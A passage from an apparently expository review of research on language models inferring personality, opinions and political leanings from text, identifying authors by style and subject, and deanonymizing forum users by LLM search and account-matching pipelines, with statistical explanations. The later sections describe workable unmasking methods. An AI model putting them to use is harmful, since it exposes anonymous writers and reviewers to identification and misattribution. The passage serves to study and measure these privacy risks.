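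A correlation of .29 is low. Its square, about 8%, is the share of the variation in self-reports that the model's scores account for. It may be easier to picture two random users and ask which of them is more extraverted. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance of getting the order right is

P(right order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 59% for a correlation of .29, compared with 50% for a coin flip. That could be useful to an advertiser with a million users, but it provides very little information about any one of them.

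Specialised programs did somewhat better. Peters and Matz cite earlier work by Park and colleagues, who trained a predictor on Facebook posts paired with questionnaire scores and reached an average correlation of .37, or 62% on the two-person question. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came fairly close to that accuracy without such training.

A correlation is also unaffected by errors that shift everyone's score by the same amount. Both GPT models rated people as less conscientious and less agreeable than those people rated themselves, so the scores were better for ranking people than for describing one person.

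### Interviews, diaries and chatbot conversations

Later models have not clearly improved on these results when simply asked to score a text. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians. Even after averaging the scores across both models and both years, they found correlations with self-reports of only .13 to .23. The two models' scores correlated much more strongly with each other, at .58 to .83. The models evidently processed the posts in similar ways, but their agreement is poor evidence that either is accurate.

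*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested models on interviews with 518 Americans about recent events in their lives. No model's correlation for any trait exceeded .25. When the researchers cut the text to 100 tokens, roughly a paragraph, most correlations fell below .06. Although the scores were inaccurate, the models gave nearly the same ones when asked again.

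*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that used the same interviews but added training. Without extra training, GPT-5 mini scored between −.09 and .16. After training on 80% of the participants, the older GPT-4.1 mini scored .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness on the rest, but it still failed on openness (−.14).

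The high score of .72 may not come from detecting personality. The test set had only about 104 people, and the sample pooled firefighters, multiple sclerosis patients, injured adults, students and others, whose interviewers asked them different questions. If these groups differ in average conscientiousness, a trained model could score well by recognising who is a firefighter. A simpler method in the same paper did better on conscientiousness after training on 82 people (.58) than on 414 (.48). That would make sense if the method mainly learned group membership, although the researchers suggest that an untuned setting may be partly responsible. Correlations within each group would help show whether the model detects personality.

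*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result. Seven commercial models scored people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. Their scores agreed with self-reports at least about as well as established benchmarks do, including ratings by people who know them. Averaging all seven models' scores worked best. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues suggest that free-flowing narratives reveal more than answers to set questions. But they also tested smaller models, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the text.

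Chatbot conversations fall in between. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained RoBERTa, a small older language model, to sort users into three levels of each trait. On conversations about relationships and personal reflection, its accuracy for extraversion was 44% above the baseline. If the three levels were equally common, this would be a rise from 33% to 48%. In *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, Desmarais (2026) reports a best accuracy of 61%, with more success on longer histories and little on conscientiousness, the trait that the trained model did best on in the interviews.

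A chatbot can also ask questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) told a GPT-4 chatbot to draw out information relevant to personality. Its average correlation reached .44, or 65% on the two-person question. This differs from inferring traits from text someone wrote for another purpose, because a good question can get the person to describe the trait outright.

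### How unreliable labels cap the score

Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1 with a noisy questionnaire. Suppose that each score is the sum of a person's real trait level and random noise. The questionnaire's *reliability*, R, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the trait:

R = variance of trait / variance of score

A perfect predictor outputs the trait itself. Its correlation with the score is the covariance of the two divided by both standard deviations. Because the noise is unrelated to the trait, that covariance is just the variance of the trait, so

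highest possible r = variance of trait / (SD of trait × SD of score) = SD of trait / SD of score = √R

With a reliability of 0.7, the highest possible correlation is √0.7, or about .84. An imperfect model's correlation shrinks by the same factor, so dividing the measured figure by √R estimates how well the model tracks the trait itself. Marengo and colleagues made this correction. Their questionnaire had only two items per trait, and its reliability was low:

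| Trait | Reliability | Highest possible r | Measured r | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .70 | .84 | .23 | .27 |
| Conscientiousness | .56 | .75 | .17 | .23 |
| Neuroticism | .53 | .73 | .13 | .18 |
| Openness | .42 | .65 | .20 | .31 |
| Agreeableness | .32 | .57 | .14 | .24 |

The models seem best at extraversion before the correction and at openness after it. The correction may overstate the models' ability, because the researchers estimated reliability from how well the two items for a trait agreed, and short questionnaires often use items that cover different sides of a trait.

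Longer scales are usually more reliable. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gives a pooled reliability of .78 from published studies in which people took the same questionnaire twice, which puts the ceiling at .88. The ceiling is higher than the correlation between people's two attempts because both attempts contain noise, whereas a perfect predictor contains none. For the same reason, a perfect predictor can match people's answers more often than people repeat them. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), people repeated their own survey answers 82% of the time and a language model predicted them 76% of the time, but the model could be more than six points below the ceiling. If the questions were all yes-or-no and each answer had an independent 10% chance of being a slip, people would repeat themselves 82% of the time and a perfect predictor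 would be right 90% of the time.

This ceiling can look like a plateau in ability. For example, three successive models that correlate with the trait itself at .80, .95 and 1.00 would score .67, .79 and .84 against labels with a reliability of 0.7. Later models could not score above .84, because the third already predicts the trait perfectly. Someone who took 1 as the maximum score would wrongly conclude that progress had stalled well short of it.

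Current models are far from that point. The corrected correlations on Facebook posts reach only .31. In the interviews, GPT-5 mini's weak scores can't be mainly due to the labels, because a trained model reached .72 on the same labels.

Differences in reliability can also create a false trend between studies. GPT-4 averaged .31 on Facebook posts in 2023, while the newer GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro together averaged .17 in 2025, an apparent decline. Correcting for reliability raises the later figure to .25 and closes about half the gap. The later study also controlled for sex and age, and its participants were Italian, so the remaining gap is weak evidence of a difference between the models.

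### Predicting one attitude from another

People's opinions on unrelated subjects often go together. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 Americans how much they agreed with 64 statements. Those who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society, with a correlation of .58.

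The researchers then gave GPT-4o three or eight of a person's answers and asked it to predict, on a five-point scale, their answer to another statement, the target. If the given statements were similar to the target, a model could do well by more or less copying the nearest answer. To rule this out, Ma and Powell also ran a version in which none of the given statements overlapped much in meaning with the target. As a practical upper limit, they trained a separate statistical model for each statement on the participants' own data.

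| Answers given to GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Trained model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 similar | 43.5% | 47.7% | 29.4% |
| 8 similar | 45.2% | 49.6% | 29.4% |
| 3 dissimilar | 40.4% | 44.4% | 29.4% |
| 8 dissimilar | 41.9% | 45.5% | 29.4% |

With eight answers, GPT-4o closed 78% of the gap between chance and the trained model's performance in both versions. This shows it had learned which opinions go together in America and was not just matching words. The researchers made the task easier by picking the dissimilar statements that best predicted the target in the human data. GPT-4o also worked from explicit survey answers, so the experiment does not show that a model can extract attitudes from ordinary prose.

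The 29.4% baseline is also easy to beat. It is above the 20% expected from picking one of five answers at random, so it presumably accounts for some answers being more common. Always choosing the most common answer to each statement would probably score higher.

Other models have failed to beat harder baselines. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports a test in which four language models predicted how individuals had answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. A simple lookup of how people with the same demographics answered was right 58.9% of the time, and no model beat it. On questions from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, one version of Claude Haiku scored 17.0% and the lookup 38.8%. The lookup had an advantage because it used other respondents' answers, which the models did not see. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) uses a baseline that requires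 no information about the person, only how often other respondents gave each answer.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, predicting each question's average answer for everyone beat the language model. The model recovered only about a tenth of the stable, question-specific differences between people. The same people's earlier answers to the same questions predicted more than half of those differences, so the model was missing predictive information.

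### Political views from ordinary posts

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could tell Republicans from Democrats by their posts. They used 3,511 users of Debate.org, a debating site, who had stated their party. They also took about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum, and assumed that these users supported that side. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of the model's answers for each party that were right with the share of that party's supporters it found. Random guessing scores .50.

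GPT-4o scored .65 from a single Debate.org argument and .62 from one user's comments in a single Reddit forum. The best conventional classifiers, which the researchers trained for the task, scored .61 and .58. GPT-4o therefore does only modestly better than chance from one text, and slightly better than older methods.

Combining several texts by the same person helps much more. The researchers took a majority vote among only GPT-4o's most confident guesses. For posts outside the politics category, this raised the score to .69 on Debate.org and .80 on Reddit. GPT-4o's least confident guesses were no better than chance, while its most confident ones scored above .80.

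On Debate.org, posts about religion revealed nearly as much as posts about politics (.74 against .75), while posts about sports, music and films revealed less. Some clues were not overtly political. Mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift, for example, helped the model because Americans now associate each with one political side. The results held when the researchers used a classifier to remove political content from the general posts.

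These scores come from a sample of partisans that included no independents or people with mixed views, and the Reddit users in it were popular among fellow partisans. Accuracy on the general public would therefore be lower, though models newer than GPT-4o may do better.

A choice between two parties is also easier to infer than most political questions. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to infer from the ChatGPT histories of 212 Indians how they voted in 2024. Its F1 score was .52, lower than for any of the other five attributes they tested on those histories.

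### Inference and stereotyping

Suppose 90% of the people who ask a chatbot about Linux are men. A model that answers "man" for all of them is right 90% of the time and wrong about every woman. It can't use this pattern to distinguish one Linux user from another.

Zaman and Garimella found errors of this kind in a larger sample of 1,057 ChatGPT users from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated demographic facts, then had Llama guess each user's gender, age bracket and country. Llama guessed gender correctly for roughly 76% of users, while always answering "man" would have been correct for 66%. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. It identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over, and it got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistanis. In its explanations, it often treated technical questions as a sign of a man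 and fluent English as a sign of an American. The errors follow the same pattern, although a model's explanations can be unreliable.

One could reply that sound inference uses priors, and that a model that ignored them would make more mistakes. Only 6% of the users were 45 or over. By Bayes' rule, a clue would have to be more than seven times as common among them as among users aged 25 to 34 before "45 or over" became the more likely answer of the two. A model that gives only its best guess will miss most members of a small group even if its reasoning is faultless. Llama's answers about gender also look fairer when judged by how often each answer was correct. It was right 76% of the time when it answered "woman" and 79% when it answered "man", so someone using its guesses could trust both about equally.

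In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences drawn from their own conversations. The users were mostly curious, but inferences that misrepresented them were one of the main causes of discomfort.

The reply also fails if the prior is wrong for the people in question. When Llama named a country outside the study's four, it chose the United States or Britain 91% of the time. That might be a sensible guess for English-speaking ChatGPT users worldwide, but it was always wrong in this study. Asking for probabilities instead of a single answer would show how much probability the model assigned to Pakistan.

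A model can also overestimate the strength of a real correlation. In Ma and Powell's data, the correlations between people's attitudes ranged from −.65 to .76, but those implied by GPT-4o's predictions clustered near −1 and 1. GPT-4o made predictions as if one opinion almost determined another, which works worst for people with unusual combinations of views.

One way to separate the two is to test whether a model can still rank people within a group, as Peters and Matz did for personality. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted than men, although the women's self-reports showed no such differences, and on several traits the models' errors were larger for men. But the ratings correlated with self-reports about as well among men as among women, and adjusting the scores for gender did not significantly change the correlations. The same was true of age. The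 models' ratings were biased by group, but their modest ability to tell people apart did not come from guessing gender or age.

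## Naming the author of a single text

Authorship is easier to score than beliefs or personality because a guessed name is either right or wrong. It is also much harder to guess by luck because there are so many possible answers.

### Three versions of the task

*Verification* means deciding whether two texts have the same author. Guessing is right half the time if half of the pairs match. In closed-set attribution with N candidates, guessing is right one time in N. In open-world attribution, the model can miss an author whose work was in its training data because it never generates the name as a candidate, and it will almost never name an author who was not in that data.

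A longer list makes the task harder because the true author has to beat everyone else on it. Suppose that a model scores how well the text fits each candidate, and that the true author outscores any given rival with probability *a*. If these comparisons were independent, the chance of the true author coming first would be

P(true author first) = a^(N − 1)

| Chance of beating each rival | 1 rival | 26 rivals | 3,671 rivals |
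|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 77% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% | 2.5% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.7% | 69% |

A model that is nearly perfect with two candidates can be useless with a few thousand, because it has to rank the true author above every other candidate. In practice, accuracy falls less steeply than it would if these comparisons were independent. When a text has an unusual style or subject, the model can rule out almost all the wrong candidates at once, but when a text is bland, many of them seem to match it better than the true author does.

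*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) measured verification and attribution on the same texts, in ten languages. The researchers tested 47 neural models without training them for the task. Each model turned a text into a list of numbers, and they calculated how similar the lists for two texts were. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024, was the best at verification, with an equal error rate of 7.6%. But when it ranked 21,808 candidate texts by similarity to a given text, a text by the same author was in the top five only 24.7% of the time. The best model at ranking reached 25.8%.

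The two results for Llama are compatible, because a model with an error rate of 7.6% would wrongly accept more than 1,600 of the 21,808 candidates. Huang and colleagues call the ranking task open-world, but the pool contains another text by the right author, so the task is closer to choosing from a list.

### From word counts to GPT-4

In the 1960s, the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace carried out one of the best-known early studies of authorship. They compared the writing of two main candidates, Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, in the *Federalist Papers*, a series of essays defending the proposed US constitution. Hicke and Mimno (2025) point out in *Looking for the inner music* that Hamilton's use of the word "upon" may be enough to tell the two men apart. A method like this needs enough text for the word to turn up, and enough of each candidate's writing to know how often they use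 it.

Language models can work with much less text. Hicke and Mimno trained several on sentences by 27 novelists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, then had them identify who wrote a single sentence of 20 to 50 words. The two best models were right more than half the time, while random guessing would be right 3.7% of the time. On novels left out of the training, those two models were right about 24% of the time. Part of their success therefore came from recognising a particular book, perhaps by its characters or setting, rather than the author's style.

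An academic paper's citations can also reveal who wrote it. Desai and colleagues mention that in 2003 Hill and Provost identified authors 40–45% of the time from citations alone. Later researchers reached 73% by using papers' text as well as their references.

These methods all relied on a set of candidates. *Language Models Model Us* (2024), the source of the dating-profile test, reports that the GPT-4 base model had no such set when it gave a 92% probability to Gwern as the author of a forum comment of about 300 words.

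janus tried the same thing with a comment by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes. The model gave "Beth" a probability of 5.9%, behind "adam" at 7.9%, "ev" at 7.6% and "Daniel" at 6.3%. Its first guess was wrong, but it had still picked up a lot of evidence. For Gwern's comment it had given "Beth" only 0.005%, so switching to Barnes's own comment raised the probability about 1,100-fold. The same comparison for Gwern gives a rise of only about 35-fold, from 2.4% to 85%. The model named Gwern and not Barnes largely because it considered Gwern a likelier author of such comments to begin with.

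### Kelsey Piper's drafts

When a company releases a new model, Kelsey Piper pastes in unpublished writing and asks who wrote it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and Piper described the results in The Argument:

| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a column on a Ukrainian television series (125 words) | Kelsey Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
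| School progress report | Kelsey Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Kelsey Piper | Kelsey Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel (about 500 words) | Kelsey Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Kelsey Piper | Kelsey Piper | not reported |

A week earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had confidently attributed the film review to Elizabeth Sandifer. Piper reports Opus 4.6's answer for this text only, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much changed between the two versions.

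To rule out leaks, Piper used incognito mode with the memory feature off. A friend got the same result on another computer, and so did Piper through the API, which lets programmers use the model without the chat application.

The texts still contained clues other than style. The column was clearly by a political essayist, which rules out nearly everyone. Piper had published articles about education, the subject of the progress report. The college essay described competing in policy debates, and Piper concedes that Claude may have reasoned from that. The film review and the novel are harder to explain this way, since Piper had published nothing like them.

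The models' explanations were little help. Claude's explanation for its answer on the film review was that effective altruists, whose movement Piper has written about, famously love the film. Piper doubts this and suspects that the models make up their reasons after answering.

Opus 4.7 failed to identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names, but some of its wrong guesses were people from the same social circle. Given messages that one friend had posted in a private chat channel, it guessed two other people in the channel, one of them Piper. For other passages, it named other mutual friends. Piper attributes this to people picking up habits of style from their friends. Shared interests would have the same effect. Also, if only a few members of a group write in public, a model that recognises the group has few names to choose from.

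### Replications and the favoured-guess objection

One reader of the article pasted Piper's text into Claude, which at first named Scott Alexander and Matt Yglesias. The reader then noticed that both were on a list of favourite writers in the account's settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly answered "Kelsey Piper".

In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) describes testing Opus 4.7 on a much less famous writer, himself. He gave the model two new paragraphs about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move, a subject on which he had published at most a few passing remarks. The prompt said that the model had identified him before and asked it not to search the web. The model named him reliably when given the paragraphs, but not when given the prompt alone.

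This result was not reliably reproduced. The same test worked at least 90% of the time on one day and about 15% of the time soon afterwards, for no obvious reason. Some people who tried the prompt got Stevens's name, while others got better-known writers from the same online community. Another writer tested Opus 4.7 on eight samples of their own work, and it named them correctly for four, mostly on subjects they were known for.

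The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists more successes from 2026, including one in which Opus 4.7 recognised the writer Olli Järviniemi. A list like this can't show how often models succeed, because people have less reason to post when a model fails to name them.

Another reader of Piper's article objected that few people ask chatbots to guess who wrote a text, and that Piper has done so in public. A model trained on those posts might favour "Kelsey Piper" whenever it has to guess an author. This would explain why it named Piper as the author of both an essay from Piper's schooldays and a friend's messages.

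Some bias towards naming Piper is plausible. One Finnish writer in the community around the forum LessWrong found that Claude kept attributing their work to a better-known Finn there. But the bias would have to be extreme to explain all of Piper's results. If Opus 4.7 could not recognise Piper's writing and answered "Kelsey Piper" half the time, it would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five texts right. The reader's replication does not test for this bias, because it used Piper's text again. A better test would use many texts by similar writers and count how often the model wrongly names Piper.

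### A test on 18,677 texts

Desai and colleagues avoided these problems by testing models on thousands of authors and counting failures too. A model that always gave the same name would typically name the right author for only four or five of their 15,136 conference reviews.

They used two kinds of text to make sure that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Some had never been public with their authors' names:

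- 15,136 reviews for the ICML 2020 conference. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had helped to run the conference and did this part of the study alone, with approval from an ethics board.
- 398 reviews that six academics had written for other conferences and volunteered for the study.

The rest appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5:

- 1,559 signed reviews from 47 journals, 90 of them from *Nature* and its sister journals.
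- 120 papers on language technology.
- 206 short stories and novel excerpts by 187 authors.
- 1,258 Reddit comments from 32 subreddits, each at least 200 words long.

The researchers removed bylines, biographies and similar giveaways but kept citations of the author's own work. They tested five models: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 4 Argon from Google, GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has open weights. Each model listed its evidence, then gave one name and its confidence. For Reddit texts, the answer had to be the exact username, while for papers any co-author counted.

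| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' reviews | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 3% |
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55% | 49% | 38% | 22% | 5% |
| Papers | 46% | 35% | 32% | 23% | 8% |
| Stories | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% | 2% |
| Reddit comments | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Journal reviews | 21% | 15% | 17% | 13% | 6% |

Fable 5.2 did best on every kind of text. Anthropic released it about ten days after the researchers finished collecting the public texts, and its training data ends in June 2026, so that data is unlikely to include them.

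The low scores on journal reviews are partly due to AI-written text. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-written, and the models named the reviewer for only 1–4% of those. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 39% of the rest. For the *Nature* family of journals, whose reviewers are often prominent, it reached 78%. Accuracy on every kind of text depends heavily on how much information a model has about the author.

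The ICML result is the most impressive, given the size of the test, but the group tested was unusually favourable. Machine learning researchers publish a great deal online, and developers of language models have good reason to train on it. Fable 5.2 scored 55% when shortened first names and missing middle names were accepted, and slightly less, 50%, when the name had to match exactly.

The Reddit score would probably be lower for typical users. The researchers chose subreddits with many long posts, and prolific users contributed more comments to the sample. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 31% of the comments, but its average falls to 24% if each user counts equally. Its accuracy also varied by subject, from 79% in a C++ programming forum to 13% in an anthropology forum.

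### Subject and style

A model could name a paper's author simply by knowing who works on the topic. Desai and colleagues tested this with Opus 5.5 on 34 papers that Pangram classified as human-written. The model suggested two researchers per paper, one junior and one senior. At least one of them was an author of the paper 12% of the time when the model was given five keywords, 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% with the full text. Knowledge of the field may therefore account for most of the success on papers, although an abstract also contains some of the authors' own prose.

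For reviews, by contrast, Opus 5.5 correctly identified the reviewer 2% of the time when it saw only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time when it saw the review itself. This does not prove that it recognised the reviewer's style, because reviewers also reveal their interests in the objections they raise and the work they mention.

Rewriting the texts gives a better idea of how much the wording matters. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon disguise each author's style but keep the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy on the volunteers' reviews fell from 41% to 16%, and on Reddit comments from 17% to 10%. On papers it fell only from 35% to 31%, as one would expect if the model identifies a paper's author mainly from the subject.

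Models can also use style and subject together to identify an author. When Fable 5.2 read a new *New Yorker* story about a child with a menacing father, it named Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence. It cited the theme, the fragmentary sentences and the speech without quotation marks.

The reasons models gave in this study were more accurate than those Piper received. Desai and colleagues had Gemini check over 5,000 factual claims from four models' explanations against web searches, and it found support for about 95% of them. But a model that states a true fact about an author may not have used that fact to identify them. Most of the explanations also contained no outside facts to check.

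### With a list of candidates

Anyone trying to unmask an ICML reviewer could give the model the conference's public list of 3,672 names. When the researchers did this for 2,000 of the reviews, Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 76% of the time, up from 55% on the same reviews without the list.

The improvement is larger than it looks. Some reviewers had opted out of the public list, so at most 84% of the reviews could be matched to the right name. This means that when the true reviewer was on the list, Fable 5.2 picked the right name about 90% of the time.

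For at least a fifth of the reviews, then, the model could pick out the author from the list but did not name them without it. The list helps partly by ruling out well-known researchers who didn't review that year. Open-world scores therefore understate the risk to people in a known group, such as a company's staff or the members of a committee.

### Confidence and repeated runs

A model that names 27% of authors might seem to pose little threat to the others, or even to those it names, if nobody can tell which answers are right. But Fable 5.2's stated confidence gives a good indication. These are the results for all the recent public texts together:

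| Model | All answers right | Answers with at least 25% confidence | Of those, right | Wrong with at least 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 27% | 25% | 87% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 17% | 18% | 76% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15% | 27% | 53% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11% | 16% | 52% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 72% | 7% | 5.1% |

The last column is a share of all answers. For Fable 5.2, it amounts to roughly ten wrong names in about 3,100 answers.

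Fable 5.2 was at least 25% confident in a quarter of its answers, and these included about 80% of its correct ones. Only about 7% of its other answers were right, so a user could ignore the low-confidence guesses and lose few correct names. DeepSeek's confidence is nearly useless by comparison, since it averaged 43% while the model was right 5% of the time.

The 87% figure depends on who wrote the texts. In this sample, Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with at least 25% confidence for about 3% of texts. If it made such mistakes equally often on a set of texts with only a tenth as many authors it could recognise, its confident answers would be right about 39% of the time. An employer who ran every anonymous complaint on the internet through the model would therefore accuse many more innocent people per correct identification than one would expect from the table.

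Fable 5.2's accuracy on the Reddit comments barely changed across five runs, ranging from 29.9% to 31.1%. It was right in every run on 25% of the comments, wrong in every run on 63%, and right in only some runs on the remaining 12%.

Its individual answers were less stable, because it often switched from one wrong name to another. It gave the same name in all five runs for only 404 of 1,240 comments, and that name was right for 310 of them (77%). Checking whether a model repeats an answer is therefore another way to judge whether to trust it, even if the model does not state its confidence.

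### How much text it takes

The amount of text a model needs to name an author depends on how many plausible authors there are. Welch and colleagues' results imply a rough rate of 0.07 bits per word, so Piper's 125 words would supply about 9 bits. That is enough to pick one writer out of about 430 equally likely ones, but far short of the 33 bits needed to pick one out of everyone alive. Opus 4.7 probably made up the difference by linking the subject to Piper, who writes that sort of column. The fantasy novel offered fewer such clues, which may be why the model needed about 500 words of it.

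Desai and colleagues found that all five models did better on longer texts. Fable 5.2 correctly named the author for 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 over 4,000. Length may not be the only reason, since well-known authors may publish longer stories. Fable 5.2 also identified the writers of 68% of the volunteers' ordinary reviews but only 31% of their meta-reviews, short texts in which a senior academic sums up the other reviews. Only two of the six volunteers had written meta-reviews, so this gap could also reflect who those two were.

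*AuthBench* covers much shorter texts. This table shows how often the top five of the 21,808 candidates included a text by the same author, for the best system at each length and for a simple program that compares texts by the strings of letters they share. The last column gives the lowest error rate for verification.

| Length of text | Best system | Letter-string program | Verification error rate |
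|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 tokens | 19% | 16% | 10.4% |
| 11–100 tokens | 22% | 16% | 7.8% |
| 101–500 tokens | 44% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Over 500 tokens | 54% | 44% | 4.8% |

Scores improve most once texts pass 100 tokens, or about 75 English words. The 19% score for texts of ten tokens or fewer is surprisingly high, given that random guessing would score about 0.02%. But the letter-string program did nearly as well, so many of these matches probably come from a shared topic or a repeated phrase. The language of a text also rules out most of the pool.

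Huang and colleagues warn that length, language and genre overlap in their data, so length alone may not explain the whole pattern. Genre makes a bigger difference than length. The best systems put the right author in the top five for 84% of research papers but only 9% of media reviews. The researchers also split very long documents into pieces, so some matches among longer texts may pair two parts of the same book.

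The *AuthBench* models are small and were not instructed to look for an author, so their scores don't show how well Fable 5.2 would do on a ten-word comment. Desai and colleagues' results don't show this either, because the study excluded Reddit comments of fewer than 200 words and its shortest story had 181 words.

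## Identifying people with search tools and matched accounts

A search engine lets a model name people it could not otherwise name, including some who were absent from its training data. The model infers from the text roughly where the writer lives and what they do, then searches for people who fit. It compares these candidates with the text and either names one or *abstains* (gives no name).

The resulting score therefore measures a whole system, including the search engine and the software that connects it to the model.

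### Precision and recall

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. All of them had linked to their LinkedIn page, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. A model with web search then tried to name the user. It named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and abstained on 86 (these counts add up to 337, not 338).

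Because the system can abstain, it needs two scores:

precision = right answers / answers given = 226 / 251 = 90%

recall = right answers / people it could have found = 226 / 338 = 67%

A system that answers only when it is very confident usually has high precision and low recall. Researchers therefore often fix the precision and report the recall. "Recall at 99% precision" is the share of people a system can identify while getting no more than one answer in a hundred wrong.

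### Scientists in published interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI had asked people how they use AI at work. The company had removed some identifying details. Of the 125 scientists in the set, Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 who had talked about their past research. Their system named 11, and they judged nine right and two wrong.

The nine matches may not all be right, because the researchers checked them by comparing transcripts with academic profiles, and no interviewee confirmed a match. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026), an earlier study of the same interviews, found the published work behind six of 24 transcripts. Comparing nine matches with six is more useful than comparing the rates of 27% and 25%, because each study chose its own transcripts from the same 125. The counts are still not exactly comparable, since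 Li counted a transcript as a success when the system found the right paper, which may have several authors.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews. The model was highly confident about 124 of them on the first pass, but in 60 of those cases it had found Anthropic's dataset on the web instead of a person. After repeated runs to remove unstable answers, 43 matches remained, or 3.4% of the interviews. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) counted 53 matches in the same set, under a rule that also accepted a small group of people, such as a paper's authors.

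### Matching accounts

Searching the open web makes it hard to tell what the model contributes, so Lermen and colleagues also ran tests without web search. In the largest test, the system received 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A search step ranked the accounts by how similar their summaries were to the profile. In a reasoning step, one model chose the best match from the top 100 or rejected them all, and a stronger model, GPT-5.2, checked the choice and gave a confidence level.

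| Recall at a precision of | 90% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, comparing lists of attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search step only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the reasoning step raised recall from 4.4% to 45.1%. It picked better matches from the shortlist and gave a better indication of which matches to trust. With the search step alone, the only indication of a match's reliability was how far the best candidate stood out from the second best.

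The tenfold figure is sensitive to a single error, though. A recall of 4.4% is only 43 people, and one wrong match among 43 correct ones brings precision below 99%, so the 4.4% is roughly the share of people the search step matched before its first mistake. The gain is threefold at 98% precision and twofold at 90%. Elsewhere, the paper gives 33.0% for what seems to be the same measurement as the 45.1%.

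Recall falls as the number of candidates grows, but slowly. These figures are for 90% precision:

| Candidates | With reasoning | Search step only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

The extrapolation with reasoning uses a fitted line, where N is the number of candidates:

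recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

Each tenfold increase in candidates lowers performance by about 9 points with reasoning and 14 without. The last row assumes more than a thousand times as many candidates as the data covers, so it is little better than a guess.

Another test shows how weak clues add up. The researchers tried to match the posts of 9,781 Reddit users in the main film forum with the same users' posts in smaller ones, using only their opinions about films. Recall at 90% precision was 8.5% overall, but it rose from 3.1% for users who had mentioned just one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

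### Simulated interviews with known answers

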